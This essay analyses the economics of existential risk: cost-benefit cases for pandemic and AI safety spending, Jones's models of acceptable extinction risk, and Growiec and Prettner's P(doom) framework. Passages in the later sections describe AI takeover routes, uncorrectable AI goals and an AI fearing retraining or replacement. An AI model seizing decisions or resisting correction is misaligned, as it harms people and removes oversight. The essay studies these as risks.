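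The next premise is that governments can reduce the risk at a reasonable price. Shulman and Thornley list measures such as better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control work and research on AI safety. They estimate that these would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The items they list add up to about $320 billion, with roughly $300 billion for biological threats and at most $10 billion for AI.

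They assume that it would cut the risk of catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, and think 0.5 is a better estimate. To defend the lower figure, they ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds like ours, differing only in what we are uncertain about, and suggest that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in 1,000. This explains what the claim means but provides little evidence for it. The claim is modest, though, since 0.1 points is about a twentieth of the risk they estimate.

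The valuation is the most conventional part of the argument. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people kills at least five in nine, so reducing its probability lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. That saves 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest value of a statistical life in the Transportation Department's range, $7 million, which gives a benefit of $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the whole benefit comes after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive in 2025, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion.

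On these cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. With their preferred estimate of a 0.5-point cut, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are 20 times the cost. I would not put much weight on the exact ratio, but the benefits would still exceed the cost despite large errors in most of the inputs.

The cost of COVID-19 provides a separate argument for the pandemic measures. By one estimate, it cost the United States $16 trillion. If such pandemics occur about once a century, cutting their yearly probability from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost. This calculation doesn't rely on forecasting an unprecedented event. There is no similar record for AI catastrophes, but the $10 billion for AI safety would break even if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

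### What a democracy would accept

Shulman and Thornley also argue that the longtermist case would justify too much. If it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, then even a minuscule cut in the risk of extinction is worth extreme sacrifices by people now. A government that acted on this might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or keep colonies permanently isolated underground and trained to rebuild civilisation. To afford this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks, and voters would remove it from office.

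This argument concerns what governments can do, not whether longtermism is true. A longtermist could reply that voters are wrong. Shulman and Thornley answer that there are moral reasons to respect fellow citizens' preferences, and that longtermists lose little by compromising. They argue that the best ways of preventing extinction already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and that further spending brings steeply diminishing returns. For example, if an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping, and an escape has a 10% chance of ending in an existential catastrophe, the total risk is 1%. Halving either chance lowers the total by 0.5 percentage points, but then halving the other lowers it by only 0.25.

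The example makes diminishing returns plausible but doesn't show how quickly returns fall. If the remaining risk were still high after governments had funded everything that passed the test, the two policies could differ a great deal.

Cost-benefit analysis may also be less popular than Shulman and Thornley suppose. Their package would cost about $1,200 per American and, on their cautious assumptions, give each a benefit worth nearly $2,000. People would accept that trade only if they believed the risk estimates. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that many people find such catastrophes hard to imagine, and that politicians have little incentive to prevent them.

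### When the risk is large

Few people could pay $10 million to escape certain death, so multiplying the VSL by the risk must overstate what people would pay once the risk is large enough. The table uses the utility function from the first section to show where this happens for the 40-year-old in Jones's example, who has 40 years left and consumes $40,000 a year, or $1.6 million in total. It assumes γ = 2 and ignores discounting.

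| Risk of death removed | VSL × risk | Most the person would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $9,900 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $94,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $615,000 |
| 50% | $5 million | $1.2 million |
| 100% | $10 million | $1.4 million |

For a cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points, the error is under 1%. At 10 points, the multiplication overstates willingness to pay by more than half, and for larger cuts the result soon exceeds everything the person will ever consume. The error is small for the example programme and for Shulman and Thornley's package, but it would be large for a policy said to remove a 10% risk of extinction.

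A country also cannot spread a sudden bill over 40 years as easily as one person might. The $3.3 trillion in the example is about a sixth of the roughly $20 trillion that Americans consume in a year. If people had to pay it all within a year, each extra dollar would be harder to give up than the last, and at γ = 2 they would pay at most about a seventh of that year's consumption, or $2.8 trillion. The benefit is still enormous, but the $10 million figure overstates it somewhat.

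### Losing everyone at once

Workers who accept a dangerous job for higher pay expect their families, friends and country to outlive them. Extinction would destroy all of these too, and leave no one to inherit their money. This suggests that people would pay more to avoid a given risk of dying with everyone else than to avoid an equal risk that only they will die.

However, adding up everyone's concern for everyone else can count the same benefit twice. People who care about their neighbours care about their tax bills as well as their safety, and Shulman and Thornley accept that these two concerns tend to cancel out. But they point out that this does not apply to future generations, who would benefit from today's precautions without paying for them.

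Whether people say extinction is uniquely bad depends on how researchers ask the question. In a 2019 study that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted respondents to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked respondents to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. These answers show that many people are especially concerned about extinction once they think about it, but they don't put a dollar value on that concern.

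The parameter λ in Weitzman's theory represents the value of civilization's survival, but he had to supply its value from outside the model. Adding up individual values of a statistical life probably underestimates the loss to the living, and nobody has reliably estimated by how much.

### Lives in other countries

The example counts 330 million people, but extinction would kill about 8 billion. Counting everyone at $10 million each would raise the programme's value from $3.3 trillion to $80 trillion. Using what people in each country would pay would give a smaller figure, because the VSL is lower where incomes are lower, but it would make a poor person's survival count for less.

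Governments sometimes count foreign lives when they assess a policy. The Biden administration included harm to people abroad in its estimate of the damage done by each tonne of carbon dioxide, and Shulman and Thornley cite this as a precedent. They leave foreigners out of their main calculation because the package passes a cost-benefit test without counting them.

Countries could get around the moral question by cooperating. Shulman and Thornley cautiously value a cut in the risk of 0.1 percentage points at $646 billion to the United States, so a programme that achieved this for $1 trillion would be too expensive for the country alone. If several countries split the bill, each would gain even if it cared only about its own citizens. Without such an agreement, each has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

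### What US guidance says

In 2003 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, issued Circular A-4, which tells US agencies how to analyse the costs and benefits of regulations. Graham, who ran OMB's regulatory review office at the time, describes it as OMB's first specific treatment of how to compare benefits across generations. The circular's standard discount rates are 3% and 7% a year, though analysts may present others. A benefit of $100 a century from now is worth $5.20 today at 3% and 12 cents at 7%, so benefits to people in the distant future have little effect on the result.

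The 2003 circular does not explicitly discuss catastrophic or existential risk. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) proposed that it should. Agencies would quantify such risks where they could, and also explain their reasoning in words, because calculations with tiny probabilities and huge losses can mislead. He wrote that no public regulatory analysis had yet tried to value pandemic mitigation, the prevention of bioterrorism or the regulation of hostile AI.

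OMB published a draft revision in April 2023. LawAI (2023), a legal research institute, asked OMB to extend the draft to catastrophic and existential risks, including those far in the future, and to give more guidance on irreversible outcomes. The final version, published in November, set a default discount rate of 2%, up from 1.7% in the draft, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, an article from George Washington University. At 2%, the $100 benefit a century away is worth $13.80 today.

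The revision lasted little more than a year. On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an executive order directing OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text. In April, OMB's director revoked the revised companion guidance on federal programmes and reinstated the 1992 version (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). This second change matters for safety research because Circular A-4 covers regulations, not spending.

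Graham and Noe (2026), in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, expect several of the Biden-era changes to reappear under future presidents, perhaps in modified form. They also argue that courts increasingly require agencies to weigh benefits against costs, which supports Shulman and Thornley's view that cost-benefit analysis is a realistic way to influence policy.

Trump's order also requires an agency that proposes a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones for repeal and offset the new costs, unless the law forbids it. The order exempts national security regulations, and OMB can exempt others. Without an exemption, a regulation that cut the risk of extinction would have to meet the same requirement, even if its benefits exceeded its costs by trillions of dollars.

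## How much extinction risk faster growth could justify

Refusing to use a dangerous technology means giving up the growth it could bring. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) imagines a planner who wants to make everyone as well off as possible and can switch AI on and off. The extinction risk this planner should accept ranges from zero to one in three, depending partly on how dangerous AI is but also, to a surprising degree, on risk aversion, γ.

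### The stopping rule

The planner chooses T, the number of years to run AI. While AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g and humanity faces a hazard δ of extinction. Consumption starts at c₀ and reaches c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance of surviving is e^(−δT). To keep the problem simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Survivors then consume c for ever, and the dead have a utility of zero. Expected welfare is

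W = e^(−δT) × u(c) × N/ρ

where N is the population and ρ the discount rate. Both multiply the whole expression, so neither affects the best choice of T. A planner who cares a great deal about the distant future stops at the same moment as one who cares little.

Running AI slightly longer has a cost and a benefit. The chance of survival falls at the rate δ, which costs δ × u(c). Consumption rises at the rate g, which adds g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is marginal utility. The planner should continue while the benefit is larger and stop when the two are equal:

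u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption, which is about six in the United States today. The right side is the growth that AI offers per unit of risk, which is ten if g is 10% and δ is 1%.

At the start, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI brings a 1% chance of extinction, which is an expected loss equal to 6% of consumption in each future year. The extra growth adds 10% to consumption in those years, so the planner switches AI on. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. The planner stops AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

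How soon that happens depends on γ. If consumption, c, is 1 today, the value of a year of life at γ = 1 is 6 + log c. It reaches ten when log c is 4, so consumption has to rise by a factor of e^4, or about 55. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%. A 55-fold rise is roughly all the growth of the past 2,000 years, according to a summary of a 2023 lecture by Jones for Markus' Academy, an online series at Princeton.

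At γ = 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches ten when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. That takes only 4.5 years, and the chance of surviving that long is 96%.

| γ | Years of AI | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.25 | 13.5 | 3.8 | 13% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.3 | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

The rows for γ = 1, 2 and 3 match the results in Jones. The rows for γ = 1.5 and γ = 1.25, the value the British review recommended, use the same formula.

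If the hazard δ is 2%, AI offers only five percentage points of growth for each percentage point of risk. A year of life is already worth six years' consumption, so the planner never switches AI on in any row of the table. At γ = 1, doubling the hazard from 1% to 2% changes the best plan from 40 years of AI to none. Nobody knows the hazard to within a factor of two, so the 40-year plan is hard to take literally.

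### Why γ matters so much

A 55-fold rise in consumption increases the utility of a year of life from 6 to 10 at γ = 1, but only to 6.98 at γ = 2, where the ceiling is 7. A planner with γ = 2 who ran AI for 40 years would have a 67% chance of 6.98 and a 33% chance of zero. The average is 4.7, which is below today's 6.

Even at γ = 1, the gamble is less attractive than a 55-fold rise in income suggests. A 67% chance of a utility of 10 gives an expected utility of 6.7, only 12% more than life without AI. If the planner ran AI for 40 years and the hazard turned out to be 2% a year instead of the estimated 1%, the chance of survival would be 45% and expected utility would be 4.5, a loss of 25%, or about twice the gain when the estimate is right.

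The estimates of γ come from ordinary incomes, so they can't show whether life can get only slightly better than it is now, which is probably the most important question. A rich person a thousand years ago could not buy modern medicine or electronics at any price, so new products may raise the limit on how good life can be. Jones keeps that limit fixed. If AI raised it substantially, accepting a larger risk of extinction would make sense even for someone with a high γ.

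The value of a year of life also differs between people, which is a problem for a model with a single planner. With γ = 2 and a hazard of 1%, someone who consumes $20,000 a year, half the US average, would want AI to run for about 11 years, while someone who consumes more than about $63,000 would not want to run it at all. Jones expects people in the poorest countries to be the most willing to accept the risk, because extra consumption would benefit them most. But this assumes everyone's income grows at the same rate. In this model, a person whose income AI would not raise has no reason to accept any risk.

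There may be no planner to apply Jones's rule. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) calls collective decision-making "a big if". In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to decide for everyone. They think that such people's careers suggest unusually little fear of existential risk, and that rivalry may push them to gamble anyway. Jones's rule is therefore a poor forecast of the risk a society will face, though it is a guide to how much risk the society should want.

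### Growth without AI, and the option to pause

In Jones's stopping problem, growth ends for good when AI is turned off, so the only alternative to AI is stagnation. Tom Houlden changes this assumption in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a post for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. His version lets the economy grow by 2% a year whenever AI is off.

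If the economy would grow 2% a year without AI, the case for AI is weaker, because another year of AI adds 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10 and extinction destroys a future that would have become richer anyway. With γ just above 1, growth of 10% under AI and a hazard of 1%, the planner runs AI for 15 years instead of 37. At γ = 2, under the same assumptions, the planner does not run AI at all, instead of running it for Jones's 4.5 years, unless the discount rate is above 7%. The effect is smaller if AI raises growth to 30%, because growth without AI is then small by comparison.

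Houlden also lets the planner postpone AI while researchers make it safer. In one exercise, AI brings 30% growth, and a six-month pause lowers its hazard from 1% a year to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The results range from a loss of about 0.4% of the value of the future to a gain of 3.3%. The pause helps only when risk aversion is low and either the discount rate is low or the hazard falls to 0.9%. The least cautious planners gain the most from a pause because they intend to run AI for decades, so they benefit from the lower hazard for much longer than a planner who will stop after a few years.

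Houlden then lets the planner choose how long to pause, with the hazard falling by 10% or 20% for each year of the pause. At the 10% rate, a 5-year pause cuts the hazard from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause cuts it to 0.27%. The post originally concluded that pausing was worthwhile only if safety improved quickly and either risk aversion or the discount rate was low.

That conclusion was partly wrong. In August 2025, Houlden added a note explaining that the code had sometimes found a local optimum, a plan better than similar plans but not the best overall. With the corrected code, some pause is best in cases where the original results had none, although the old table is still in the post. In a rough check with γ = 2, a discount rate of 2%, AI growth of 30% and a hazard that falls by 10% for each year of waiting, the best pause is about 15 years and roughly doubles what the planner gains from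 AI.

These results depend on how fast the hazard falls, and nobody has measured that. Waiting makes AI safer only if people use the time to do research, as Houlden acknowledges. Jones leaves safety research out of the model but addresses it in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

### A one-time choice

A society may not be able to switch AI off after 4.5 years. In Jones's richer model, the planner decides once whether to adopt AI permanently, and all the danger comes at the moment of adoption. Let p be the probability that everyone dies then, U₀ the total welfare of a world without AI and U₁ the total welfare of a world in which AI goes well. The planner should adopt AI if (1−p) × U₁ is greater than U₀, so the highest acceptable probability is

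p* = 1 − U₀/U₁

At γ = 2, with today's consumption set to 1, welfare per person alive today is

U = 7/r − 1/(r + g)

Here r is an effective discount rate, equal to impatience plus the death rate minus the birth rate. In Jones's baseline, impatience minus the birth rate is 1% and the death rate is 1%, so r is 2%. The first term is what welfare would be if everyone lived at the ceiling from the start. The second is the shortfall in welfare while consumption is still catching up.

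Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and U₀ is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, U₁ is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 342. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/342, or about 4.9%.

Jones also considers a singularity, in which AI immediately makes consumption unlimited. The shortfall disappears and U₁ rises to 350, but the acceptable risk is still only 7.1%. The table shows Jones's results, including those for an AI that also halves the death rate.

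| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Most of the British estimates of γ lie between the first two rows. For growth of 10% and no change in deaths, the same method gives an acceptable risk of 17% at γ = 1.25 and 10% at γ = 1.5. Someone who accepts Jones's other assumptions therefore can't dismiss a 5% risk as obviously intolerable. But they should reject the 25% risk that some AI researchers and executives have mentioned, at least if AI brings only growth.

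If γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and unlimited consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and treats it as a reason to prefer values above 1. If γ is above 1, the justifiable risk depends on how high the ceiling is. At γ = 2, an AI that brought unlimited consumption would justify a 7% risk if the ceiling stayed at 7, and a 19% risk if the AI also raised the ceiling to 8.

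### Lives against lives

An AI that also halves deaths justifies far more risk, because there is no ceiling on how many years people can gain. The Markus' Academy summary describes the planner as trading "lives vs lives" instead of lives against consumption. Faster growth adds little to the risk that is justified. At γ = 2, an AI that halved the death rate would justify a risk of 26% if growth stayed at 2%, and 29% if it also raised growth to 10%.

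Houlden explains simply where these figures come from. If people have a 1% chance of dying each year, they live for 100 years on average. If they also discount their own future by 1% a year, that life is worth 50 undiscounted years. Halving the yearly chance of death raises the average lifespan to 200 years and the discounted value to 67. Someone should accept up to a 25% chance of immediate death to get 67 years instead of 50. This argument leaves out future generations, so a purely selfish person could accept it.

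The weak point of Jones's calculation is its assumption that, without AI, the death rate would stay at 1% forever. If ordinary medicine halved the death rate after 50 years, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 and 10% growth would fall from 29% to 20%. It would fall further if AI were not certain to deliver the medical advances. Jones also assumes that AI would double life expectancy at once, which would be an enormous achievement.

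Jones counts future generations, but at an effective discount rate of 2%, which gives people born a century from now little weight. Lowering the rate to 0.55% reduces the extinction risk acceptable in exchange for unlimited consumption from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% at γ = 3. As the rate approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk, because the planner is risking an endless future.

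If AI halves the death rate, however, the same change raises the acceptable risk to more than 90%. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. The effective discount rate falls to 0.05% with AI but stays at 0.55% without it, so the planner gives 11 times as much weight to the future with AI.

Jones argues that this does not depend on endless population growth, and gives another example in which a fixed number of people are born each year. If AI doubles their lifespan, it doubles the number alive at any time, and a planner who doesn't discount would accept an extinction risk of up to 50%. But this example also assumes that lifespans would never double without AI. If they would have doubled anyway, even a few centuries later, the benefit of doubling them sooner would be tiny compared with an endless future, and the acceptable risk would again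 be close to zero. For a longtermist, the acceptable risk therefore depends on whether these gains could be achieved without AI, as well as on how large they are.

harsimony points out that an AI able to double lifespans could probably also raise the birth rate, or create digital minds that count morally. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk is 52%, compared with 30% in Jones's version. With still faster population growth, it can exceed 100%, which is meaningless. The blogger then assumes that additional people, like additional dollars, add less and less to welfare. One version of this assumption reduces the acceptable risk to 36% and a stricter one reduces it to 8%. So the planner's attitude to population size can matter as much as γ, and there is even less evidence about it.

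Counting lives this way also implies that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. As Jones acknowledges, a planner who shared the common view that extinction is worse might accept less risk than the table shows.

### Growiec and Prettner's much lower limits

Growiec and Prettner reach far more cautious conclusions with a similar method. They study transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In their version, it can do every economically valuable task better than people. They divide the path to catastrophe into four steps, each with its own probability:

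- p₁: transformative AI arrives.
- p₂: it takes over the most important decisions from people.
- p₃: its goals conflict with human wellbeing from the start.
- p₄: its goals are good at first, but people cannot correct them when something goes wrong later.

The overall probability is

P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1−p₃)p₄

If each step has a probability of 50%, P(doom) is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. Growiec and Prettner show that very different beliefs can lead to a similar P(doom). One person might think that an AI takeover is likely but would probably go well, and another that a takeover is unlikely but would probably go badly. The economic consequences would differ, because in this model only a takeover brings explosive growth, and slow human decisions otherwise hold the economy back. That assumption rules out the most attractive possibility, very fast growth with people still in charge, so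 the real trade-off may be less harsh than the one in the model.

They describe five ways in which a takeover could end in disaster. The AI might not care about people and use the energy and materials they need for something else. It might pursue too narrow an idea of human welfare, leaving out something essential such as fresh water. It might pursue too broad an idea, including something deadly such as a new addictive drug. Growth might have side effects that slowly become lethal. Finally, the AI might stop working after people have lost the ability to live without it.

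The table shows how much extinction risk the planner would accept if AI raised growth from 1.75% to 30% and the discount rate were 3%. The last column shows the earliest date at which extinction could occur and AI still be worthwhile, if extinction were certain to follow eventually.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 years |
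| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

Growiec and Prettner consider γ = 1.5 realistic. At that value, the planner would accept up to a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. One sentence in their paper gives this limit as 0.0028%, apparently by mistake, since it contradicts both their results and their discussion. They also consider an AI that starts out well but might cause extinction after 50 years because nobody can correct it. The planner would accept up to a 1.2% chance of this. If the hazard keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner should never adopt AI.

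The limit of 0.28% is dozens of times lower than Jones's method would suggest because the two models value being alive differently. Jones takes this value from the value of a statistical life (VSL), whereas Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times this minimum, which would put the minimum at less than a dollar a year for an American who consumes $40,000 a year.

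This makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption at γ = 1.5 and about 47,000 at γ = 2. No evidence on how people trade money against danger supports such figures. If a year of life were worth six years' consumption, as in Jones, the acceptable risk in the same model would be about 16% at γ = 1.5 and 8% at γ = 2. The very low limits therefore seem to come from an unrealistic subsistence level, and I would not use them as evidence that even a 1% risk is too high.

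James Pethokoukis, who writes a newsletter in favour of faster growth, argued soon after the paper appeared that its conclusions depend entirely on assumptions about risk and the value of the future that nobody can prove (*The economics of AI apocalypse*, 2025). The problem with the subsistence level supports this complaint, but correcting that problem does not make the acceptable risk arbitrary. If life expectancy does not rise and γ is between 1.25 and 2, most reasonable versions of the one-time choice give a limit between a few per cent and about 30%.

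Pethokoukis also thinks the paper neglects dangers that AI might reduce, such as pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. Growiec and Prettner reply that AI could make some of these dangers worse, for example by designing deadly pathogens, and that the dangers on this list are much smaller than the danger from AI. Still, reducing them could justify accepting somewhat more risk from AI. Suppose other threats carried an 8% risk of extinction per century, which is probably too high, and AI eliminated it. In Jones's model at γ = 2 and 10% growth, the acceptable risk from AI would rise from about 5% to about 9%.

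AI could also go badly without causing extinction. Growiec and Prettner count permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future, as equivalent to extinction. Jones's one-time choice can distinguish between such outcomes if extinction's utility of zero is replaced with another number. At γ = 2 and 10% growth, the planner would accept up to a 4.9% risk of extinction but only a 2.5% risk of a fate as bad as ordinary life is good. If consumption merely halved and then grew by the usual 2% a year, the limit would be 40%, but this figure leaves out any harm beyond lost consumption, such as people losing control of their future.

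## How much to spend on reducing the risk

The planner in Jones's growth models can use AI or refuse it, but cannot pay to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI in any case and asks how much of its income a society should give up to make extinction less likely.

### The basic arithmetic

Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone within the next two decades. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, removing that risk is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person, about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or a little under 6% of GDP, which Jones rounds to 5%. The calculation counts only people alive today. The economist Justin Wolfers has since presented a version of it to a general audience.

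Many AI researchers estimate a risk above 1%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. But the $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the risk completely. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth a tenth as much, so the right budget depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

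### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones supports the arithmetic with the US response to Covid-19. The disease killed about 0.3% of the population, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP as they stayed at home and businesses closed. If the danger from AI is at least as large, a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

The precedent shows that a rich country will accept a large loss of income to avoid deaths, but it is weak evidence for any particular amount. Jones acknowledges that there is little reason to think 4% was the right figure. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 0.3% risk of death is worth $30,000 per person, about nine times what Americans gave up, so either they did too little or the standard value is too high for this purpose. The 0.3% is also the death rate after people took precautions, so it doesn't measure how many deaths the lost income prevented.

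People who stayed at home also protected themselves and their families first. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) points out that safety research offers no such private advantage, because if it prevents extinction, it protects people who paid nothing just as much as those who paid.

### A model of safety spending

To find the best amount, Jones needs a formula for how spending lowers the risk. With the symbols slightly rearranged, it is

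p(s) = p₀ × [1 − φ + φ × (1−ξ)^(sT)]

Here p₀ is the probability of extinction if nobody spends anything, and T is the number of years before the danger arrives. Society spends a share s of GDP on safety in each of those years, so it spends sT years' worth of GDP in total. The parameter φ (phi) is the share of the risk that spending can remove, and ξ (xi) is the fraction of that share that one full year's GDP would eliminate.

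In Jones's middle case, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, spending one year's GDP eliminates half of the removable part, and the danger arrives in ten years. Spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%, and a third lowers it to about 0.56%. Each reduction is half the size of the one before, and no amount of spending brings the risk below 0.5%.

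Society should keep spending until

u′(c) = −p′(x) × βV

The left side is the marginal utility of consumption. On the right, −p′(x) is how much one more dollar lowers the probability of extinction when safety spending is x. V is the welfare people will enjoy after the dangerous period if they survive it, and β discounts that welfare for impatience. While the right side is larger, another dollar does more good spent on safety than on consumption. More safety spending narrows the gap, because people with less left to consume value each dollar more and each extra dollar spent on safety removes less risk.

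In the middle case, with γ = 2, Jones finds that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. If the danger is 20 years away, it is 10.2% a year, because there is more time to do the work.

Jones then gives some weight to future generations by adding one generation as large as today's population. Each member has a whole life to lose, which Jones values at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This raises the best amount to spend in the middle case from 15.8% to 29.5%.

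Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also runs 10 million simulations that draw them at random. The risk ranges from 0% to 2%, the share of it that can be removed from 0% to 100%, the effectiveness of spending a year's GDP from 0% to 99%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time available from 5 to 20 years.

| Simulations | Average best spending | Best amount is zero | Best amount is at least 1% of GDP |
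|---|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 8.1% of GDP | 33% of cases | 65% of cases |
| One future generation added | 18.4% | 15% | 84% |
| Risk of up to 10%, only people now alive | 20.7% | 13% | 87% |

The best amount to spend is zero when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones estimates that in the middle case, the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth. The best amount would fall to zero if spending were five times less effective, or if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

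### A mismatch in the model

These percentages are higher than the original calculation can justify. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each American about $134,000. In the middle case, it lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. Removing the entire risk would be worth only $100,000 per person.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones treats the years before the danger as one long period and counts the sacrifice of consumption only once, however many years the period lasts. But the value of life in the model is about 180 times the consumption of a single year, not of the whole period. Putting both in the same units means dividing the value of life by the length of the period, which is ten years in the middle case.

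| Case | Jones's formula | Sacrifice counted every year |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0 |
| Risk of 1% (middle case) | 15.8% | 0 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| Risk of 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 1%, one future generation added | 29.5% | 4.9% |

With this correction, the first dollar spent in the middle case buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and spending becomes worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. A rough recalculation over Jones's full range of assumptions suggests that some spending is worthwhile in about 15% of cases, instead of 67%. The claim that most plausible assumptions justify spending at least 1% of GDP therefore doesn't hold for people who care only about those now alive, unless the risk is well above 1% or safety spending works better than Jones assumes.

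The first spending may well reduce the risk by more than Jones's formula implies. The formula uses a single number, ξ, for what spending an entire year's GDP would achieve, and applies the same curve to the first billion dollars. In the middle case, $100 billion lowers the risk by only about 0.0012 percentage points, or about one part in 800 of the total. A young field may still have cheap discoveries to make, in which case the first $100 billion would do far more than this and the next trillion far less, but no one has measured the effect of either amount.

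A simpler test, which doesn't need the curve, compares the spending with the value of the lives it would save. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Spending $100 billion on safety would therefore be worth the cost if it lowered the risk of extinction by at least 0.003 percentage points, or about 1 in 34,000. Lowering the risk from 1% to 0.99% would save 34,000 lives on average, worth $340 billion.

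### Smaller risks

Some economists would put the risk far below 1%. The table repeats the opening calculation for smaller risks, again assuming the danger is spread over 20 years.

| Risk removed | Worth per person | Worth per year, whole country | Share of GDP | Part of the risk that $100 billion must remove to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | $1.7 trillion | 5.9% | 0.3% |
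| 0.1% | $10,000 | $170 billion | 0.6% | 3% |
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $17 billion | 0.06% | 29% |

If the risk is 0.1%, spending 1% of GDP a year would be too much even if it removed the whole risk. If the risk is 0.01%, a $100 billion budget would have to remove nearly a third of it to be worth the money, which is a lot to expect from research on a poorly understood problem. A $1 billion programme would only have to remove 0.3% of the risk. So people who think the danger is tiny have good reason to reject spending on the scale seen in the pandemic, but they need a further argument to reject spending a few billion dollars.

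### Replies from other economists

The economist Joshua Gans heard Jones present the paper at a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference on transformative AI, and replied in a blog post. Gans thinks that the only known way to reduce the risk from a superintelligent AI is to slow AI development dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. Gans argues that this value should also reassure us. Such an AI is usually expected to kill people because it sees them as a threat to its existence, and people have no reason to threaten something so useful to them. The AI would therefore have no reason to kill them unless it stopped being useful. Gans is more worried that people will use weaker systems to do harm before a superintelligent AI exists.

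If this argument is right, it removes one motive for an AI to attack, but not the other routes to disaster that Growiec and Prettner describe, such as an AI that is indifferent to people and takes the energy and materials they need. People can also value AI in general while planning to retrain or replace a particular system, which might then have something to fear. Gans does worry about misuse, which is one of the two dangers that motivate Jones, whose example is a virus designed with AI's help. Gans's argument is therefore a reason to lower the estimate of the risk, perhaps by a lot, but the estimate would have to fall very far before small safety budgets stopped being worthwhile.

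Slowing AI could be worthwhile despite its commercial value, because companies and their customers get most of the gains from a new system while everyone shares the risk. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones compares the AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by acting selfishly but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A company that slows down alone gives up its lead and may barely reduce the danger.

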